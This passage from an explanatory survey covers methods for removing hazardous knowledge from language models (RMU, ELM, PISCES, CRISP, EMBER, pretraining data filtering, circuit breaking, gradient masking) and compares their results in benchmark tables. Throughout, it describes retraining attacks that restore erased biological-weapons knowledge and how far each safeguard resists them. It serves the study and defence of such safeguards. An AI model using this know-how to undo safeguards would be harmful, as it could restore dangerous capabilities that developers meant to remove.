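The damage from capping still depends on which direction is used. When Lu and colleagues switched to a very similar one, the models lost more ability on tests that included mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. The threshold can also be wrong for inputs unlike those used to set it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds set on English text don't carry over to other languages, where ordinary activations may lie on the wrong side, so a method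 meant to correct occasional bad tokens could steer normal ones.

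## Removing dangerous knowledge: editing against data filtering

Steering and capping change how a model behaves but leave its knowledge in place. That is a problem if the knowledge is dangerous, such as how to make a biological weapon, especially if the developer publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads them can switch off a steering vector or train away the refusals. The developer can instead try to erase the knowledge from the finished model, or filter it out of the training text so that the model never learns it. Erasure takes a tiny fraction of the computation, but it often damages knowledge of related topics, and retraining can bring much of the erased knowledge back. The effects of filtering last longer, but it requires a new training run and discards many harmless documents.

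### How to tell whether knowledge is gone

Most erasure experiments use harmless topics such as Harry Potter or golf. For hazardous topics, researchers use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons development whose answers are not dangerous in themselves. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, and researchers usually treat a score near that as success.

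Researchers check for damage to related knowledge by measuring accuracy on neighbouring topics. After erasing Harry Potter, for example, they ask the model about *The Lord of the Rings*. MMLU is a poor substitute because it averages over 57 subjects. If an edit lowered a model's score by 40 points in two of them, and all subjects counted equally, the overall score would fall by only 1.4 points.

A further test is to retrain the edited model on text about the erased topic and ask the test questions again. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, first remove from this text any passage that answers a test question. If accuracy still recovers, the edit probably hid the answers without removing them from the weights.

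### Turning activations into noise

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) dates from 2024 and remains a common baseline. It fine-tunes a model so that text on the unwanted topic produces meaningless activations, by reducing

L = ‖h'(x_f) − c u‖² + α ‖h'(x_r) − h(x_r)‖²

Here x_f is text on the unwanted topic and x_r is other text. The original model's activations at a chosen layer are h, and those of the model in training are h'. The first term pushes activations on the unwanted topic towards a random direction u, scaled by c, which gives later layers little useful information. The second term keeps activations on other text close to the original model's, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

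A random vector is unlike anything the later layers normally receive, so RMU risks the problem Li and Janson call spoofing. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) found in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* that the activations of a model edited with RMU had abnormal lengths through all the remaining layers. They suspect this makes the model's writing less fluent.

### Giving the model something else to write

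Their own method, ELM (erasure of language memory), specifies what the model should write when the unwanted topic comes up. It compares the model's predictions after two prefixes, one describing the author as an expert on the topic and the other as a novice. The target probability of each next token v is

p_new(v) ∝ p(v) [p(v | novice) / p(v | expert)]^η

where η controls the strength. Suppose a technical term has a probability of 40% without a prefix, 60% after the expert prefix and 20% after the novice one, and a vaguer word takes up the rest. With η = 1, the term gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.2/0.6 = 0.13 and the vaguer word 0.6 × 0.8/0.4 = 1.2. After rescaling, the term's probability is 10%.

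ELM trains small add-on matrices in the early layers so that the model produces these probabilities but still matches the original model's predictions on other text. It is closer to ordinary fine-tuning than RMU is, because it doesn't involve locating the knowledge inside the model.

This training covers only the next token in human-written documents, but a model answering a question has to continue from its own output. Small models trained this way can produce gibberish when someone asks about the erased topic. ELM therefore adds a fluency term, which trains the model on continuations generated with the adjusted probabilities.

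Gandikota and colleagues measured fluency as the perplexity a separate model assigned to the edited model's answers about the erased topic. The table shows results for Zephyr 7B, an open chat model.

| Zephyr 7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Perplexity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% | 24.8 |
| ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% | 10.9 |
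| ELM without the fluency term | 27.6% | 26.4% | 55.7% | 29.8 |

Dropping the fluency term made the erasure look slightly better and lowered MMLU by less than a point, but it nearly tripled the perplexity of the answers. RMU's answers were also much less fluent than ELM's, although RMU had the higher MMLU score. In two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, dropping the fluency term made almost no difference. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that larger models better distinguish text on the unwanted topic from other text.

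Low perplexity doesn't guarantee a good answer. In Llama 3 8B, RMU cut MMLU accuracy from 62.1% to 40.1%, yet the perplexity of the model's answers fell from 9.1 to 4.1, perhaps because they had become repetitive and so easier to predict. Fluent answers can also be irrelevant. When Gandikota and colleagues used a bioweapons prompt to attack a model edited with ELM, it described a Japanese band.

### Editing the weights that hold a concept

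SAE features allow more targeted editing. CRISP, a 2026 method, finds features that are much more active on text about the unwanted topic than on neutral text, then fine-tunes the model to keep them inactive on that topic. Unlike clamping, this changes the weights, so the model can run without the SAE afterwards.

PISCES, the method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, edits the weights without fine-tuning. It relies on the fact that an MLP block's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

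MLP(x) = Σ a_i v_i

The vectors v_i are rows of a weight matrix, and the input determines only the amounts a_i. PISCES passes each v_i through an SAE to identify the features it contains. To find the features for a concept such as Harry Potter, it shortlists features by which words they make more or less likely, and a person reviews the shortlist. PISCES then sets the chosen features to negative values in the vectors that contain them most strongly, and converts the result back into weights.

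Suppose the highest value of a Harry Potter feature in any vector is 10, and three other vectors have values of 8, 6 and 1. With a threshold of half the maximum, PISCES edits the vectors with values of 10, 8 and 6 but not the one with 1. It skips weak matches because each edited vector adds a small reconstruction error. MMLU accuracy tended to fall more for topics that required editing more features, with a correlation of −0.64 across 11 topics.

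EMBER, introduced by Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, edits the vectors that represent tokens before they reach the first layer. It breaks each token's embedding e into features z_i shared with a few other tokens, in amounts y_i. It then subtracts the features that belong to the unwanted topic:

e' = e − δ Σ y_i z_i

The sum covers only those features, and δ is the strength of the edit. If the embedding of "Harry" consisted of three units of a wizardry feature and two of a first-name feature, an edit with δ = 1 would leave only the first-name part. A smaller Gemma model edited this way could still discuss Prince Harry but no longer recognised Harry Potter.

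### Damage to neighbouring topics

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased the same 11 topics with several methods, choosing the best of 100 settings for each method, topic and model. The table gives each score as a percentage of the unedited model's score. MEMIT is the fact-editing method from the calibration experiments.

| Model and method | Erased topic | Neighbouring topics | MMLU | Erased topic after retraining |
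|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MEMIT | 16% | 38% | 57% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ELM | 15% | 54% | 89% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 22% | 77% | 92% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14% | 84% | 97% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT | 25% | 59% | 93% | 101% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ELM | 21% | 71% | 98% | 103% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8% | 87% | 99% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 8% | 88% | 99% | 65% |

Llama lost almost none of its MMLU score after ELM, but it lost 29% of its accuracy on neighbouring topics. Every other combination in the table also did more damage to neighbouring topics than to MMLU. These percentages are relative to the unedited model's score, so they can understate the damage. Suslik and colleagues report that the unedited Gemma scored 54.2% on MMLU, so keeping 57% of that score means about 31% accuracy, little better than guessing.

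PISCES did best overall, but mainly because its erasures survived retraining better. In Llama, its 1-point advantage over RMU on neighbouring topics is far smaller than the margin of error of almost 5 points either way on each figure. PISCES also depends on the SAE having a clear feature for the topic. It worked well for golf and baseball but poorly for uranium.

Suslik and colleagues erased 18 topics and found a wider gap between neighbouring topics and MMLU. They asked both four-option questions and open questions, where the model has to produce the answer itself. The table shows accuracy in Gemma 2 2B.

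| Gemma 2 2B | Erased topic, options | Erased topic, open | Neighbours, options | Neighbours, open | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 73.3% | 52.3% | 89.2% | 81.9% | 54.2% |
| RMU | 43.4% | 7.3% | 72.4% | 46.0% | 50.3% |
| CRISP | 32.9% | 2.1% | 70.9% | 41.9% | 52.6% |
| EMBER | 49.4% | 25.3% | 86.4% | 77.1% | 53.7% |
| RMU + EMBER | 29.9% | 12.0% | 80.8% | 63.8% | 51.8% |
| CRISP + EMBER | 29.2% | 10.1% | 82.0% | 69.1% | 53.2% |

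CRISP roughly halved Gemma's accuracy on open questions about neighbouring topics, while MMLU fell by only 1.6 points and the model's score for fluency and following instructions did not fall. A developer who checked only general knowledge and writing would have concluded that the edit was nearly harmless. RMU caused a similar loss in Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy on open questions about neighbouring topics fell from 79.3% to 44.9% and MMLU from 65.0% to 62.2%.

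The losses on open questions may be larger than necessary, because Suslik and colleagues chose the settings using multiple-choice questions. In the earlier experiment, with settings chosen using open questions, RMU kept 77% of Gemma's accuracy on neighbouring topics, compared with 56% here. The type of question also affects how complete an erasure looks. Suslik and colleagues left PISCES out of their main comparison because it mostly stops the model from producing an answer and works much less well when the model only has to pick one from a list. Its low scores in the first table came from open questions.

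Adding EMBER to CRISP raised accuracy on neighbouring topics by 27 points on open questions, but accuracy on the erased topic also rose, from 2% to 10%, so part of the improvement may come from weaker erasure. Weaker erasure can't explain the multiple-choice results, where the combination erased more than CRISP alone and did less damage to neighbouring topics.

EMBER's effect doesn't come from simply disturbing the embeddings. When Suslik and colleagues added random noise to the same tokens, scaled to the size of EMBER's edits, Llama's accuracy on the erased topics when the model was given answer options fell only to 76.9%, compared with 45.8% under EMBER. The noise also did less damage to neighbouring topics, where accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 85.4% under EMBER.

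EMBER edits the embeddings of at most 174 of Llama's tokens, so the damage to its writing occurs mostly around words closely tied to the erased topic. After Suslik and colleagues erased Valentine's Day using EMBER and a second edit to the MLP weights, Llama could still describe the scent of a rose. But when asked to define romance, it described a style of music, and when asked for a romantic film, it got stuck in a loop. Methods that leave the embeddings alone showed the same pattern. EMBER's edits cover only English tokens, so they would not suppress the topic in questions asked in other languages.

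### How much knowledge comes back

The retraining tests suggest that many erasures are shallow. In Llama, a little retraining brought accuracy back to 93% of its original level on topics erased with RMU and to 100% on topics erased with ELM. Accuracy recovered less on topics erased with PISCES, but it still rose from 8% of its original level to 65%.

EMBER reduced how much of the erased knowledge returned after retraining. In Suslik and colleagues' multiple-choice test, retraining after RMU raised Llama's accuracy on the erased topics from 23% to 70%, but only to 47% when EMBER was added. With CRISP, EMBER lowered accuracy after retraining from 76% to 52%. The combination most resistant to retraining was EMBER with directional ablation of the MLP weights, which reached only 35%. However, this combination lowered the MMLU score by 4.6 points, more than RMU did, and reduced Llama's accuracy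 on open-ended questions about neighbouring topics from 79% to 56%.

### Never teaching the knowledge

If much of the knowledge survives editing, keeping the model from learning it may be more reliable. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with text related to biological threats and some without it. Filtering fine-tuning data with persona vectors also aims to stop a model from learning something unwanted, but filtering pretraining data involves hundreds of millions of documents.

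The filter uses a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a Llama model extracted from research papers on hazardous biology. It flags any document that contains at least two of them. The strictest version deletes every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version passes flagged documents to ModernBERT, a small classifier, and deletes only those that score above a threshold.

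O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with two tests drawn from WMDP's biology questions. The first shows the model the answer options and leaves out questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. The second scores each answer separately, so that the model can't compare them, and leaves out only questions that don't work in that form. Guessing gives 25% on both. The last column averages MMLU with tests of physical common sense, reading comprehension and everyday reasoning.

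| Filter | Hazardous biology, options listed | Answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

When the model couldn't compare the options, filtering reduced its accuracy to about the level of guessing. The strictest filter lowered MMLU by 1.7 points, and the version that used the classifier only in the final stage left MMLU unchanged. Differences of a point or two between separately trained models may well be due to chance.

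With the options listed, the filtered models still scored above chance (25%), probably in part because they are good at multiple-choice tests. On the full set of WMDP biology questions, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The filtered models scored 40% to 41% on that set, while Zephyr scored roughly 30% after editing with RMU or ELM. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that 25% is the wrong target for the full test. A model that had lost only the dangerous knowledge could still guess well from cues such as answer length, so a score near 25% may mean that the edit also damaged its ability to handle questions about biology.

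One limit of the experiment is that the unfiltered model knew little to begin with. It scored 43% on questions where Llama 3.1 8B scores 65%, so filtering had only a modest amount of learning to prevent. Another limit is that the filter came from the same collection of papers as the test questions. A developer who had to define dangerous knowledge without such a collection might build a less accurate filter.

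### Filtering against circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues compared data filtering with circuit breaking, an internal method similar to RMU. Circuit breaking trains add-on matrices at several layers so that activations on hazardous text become orthogonal to the original ones, while activations on other text stay the same. Before any tampering, the two approaches performed about equally. Circuit breaking suppressed more knowledge when the answer options were listed, and filtering suppressed more when they were not. Both had only minor effects on general ability.

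The filtered models resisted a retraining attack substantially better than the models with circuit breaking. The attack used 305 million tokens from papers on hazardous biology and ran for up to 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards, which typically fail within a few hundred steps.

When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the hazardous knowledge quickly returned in the models with circuit breaking but not in those trained on filtered data. A company that fine-tuned an edited model on its own documents might therefore restore the knowledge by accident.

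Filtering does not make tampering impossible. Someone able to run 10,000 steps could run more at little extra cost, so the main obstacle is probably finding good training text. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and questions cost over $200,000.

Filtering also offers no protection when the information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well, because they could still read and reason about biology. Models with circuit breaking did not answer well, even though the abstract contained the answer. That is useful against an attacker who gives the model a search tool, but it would presumably also frustrate a biologist who wanted help with a paper. Combining the two methods gave the best protection overall, but no model withstood being retrained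 and then asked the questions with their abstracts.

These results don't show how filtering compares with PISCES or EMBER, which resisted retraining better than RMU did. The retraining tests for those methods used different topics and far less text, so their figures can't be compared with the 10,000 steps.

### What filtering costs

A single training run took about five days on 128 GPUs, or 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that erasing one topic from Llama 3.1 8B with RMU takes 1.1 × 10¹⁶, almost three million times fewer. Running the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, so filtering adds little work for a developer who is about to train a model anyway. A developer who discovers a dangerous topic afterwards would have to train the model again to filter it out.

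The filter also discards many harmless documents. The blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set, but a Llama model classified only 11% of about 75,000 flagged web documents as hazardous. If that is right, nearly nine in ten web documents that the strictest filter deleted were harmless. Even with the classifier, the filter removed a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting code.

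O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier to discard too much so that it wouldn't miss hazardous text. At a conventional threshold of 0.5, it would have removed 0.9% of documents from the main training stage instead of the blocklist's 8.4%. They acknowledge that losing so much text may change the model in ways that standard benchmarks don't detect. They tested school and college biology separately, but not other subjects that the filter often removed, such as the economic and social effects of the pandemic. Questions on those subjects would be equivalent to the neighbouring-topic tests that exposed the damage from CRISP and RMU.

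O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the deleted facts with false ones, by adding papers that another model had rewritten to contain errors. They expected this to make the knowledge harder to relearn, but it gave no improvement on most tests. It often raised scores on the hazardous questions, possibly because even incorrect text about biology made the model better at guessing.

Filtering seems to work for facts but not for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a smaller model that another team had trained without toxic and harmful text. That model was only slightly harder to retrain into answering harmful requests, and it was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, whereas a model can learn a willingness to comply from almost any text.

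### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Selective gradient masking is a compromise between filtering and editing. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues describe it in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), published by Anthropic. Before training, the developer reserves some of the model's weights for the unwanted topic. When a training document is labelled as covering that topic, the method zeroes the gradients of all the other weights, so only the reserved weights learn from it. After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights.

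Gradient masking is meant to cope with labelling mistakes. If a data filter misses a hazardous document, the whole model can learn from it. With gradient masking, the reserved weights already store most of what the model knows about the topic, so the model tends to rely on them for unlabelled hazardous documents too. Deleting those weights then removes much of what the model learned from these documents.

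Shilov and colleagues tested gradient masking on small models, removing one language from a model trained on two and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, gradient masking balanced removing the topic against preserving everything else better than filtering did. Recovering the removed knowledge also took several times as many retraining steps as it did after RMU. But the developer still has to choose the topic before training, and the method can't be used on a model that was trained without reserved weights to delete.
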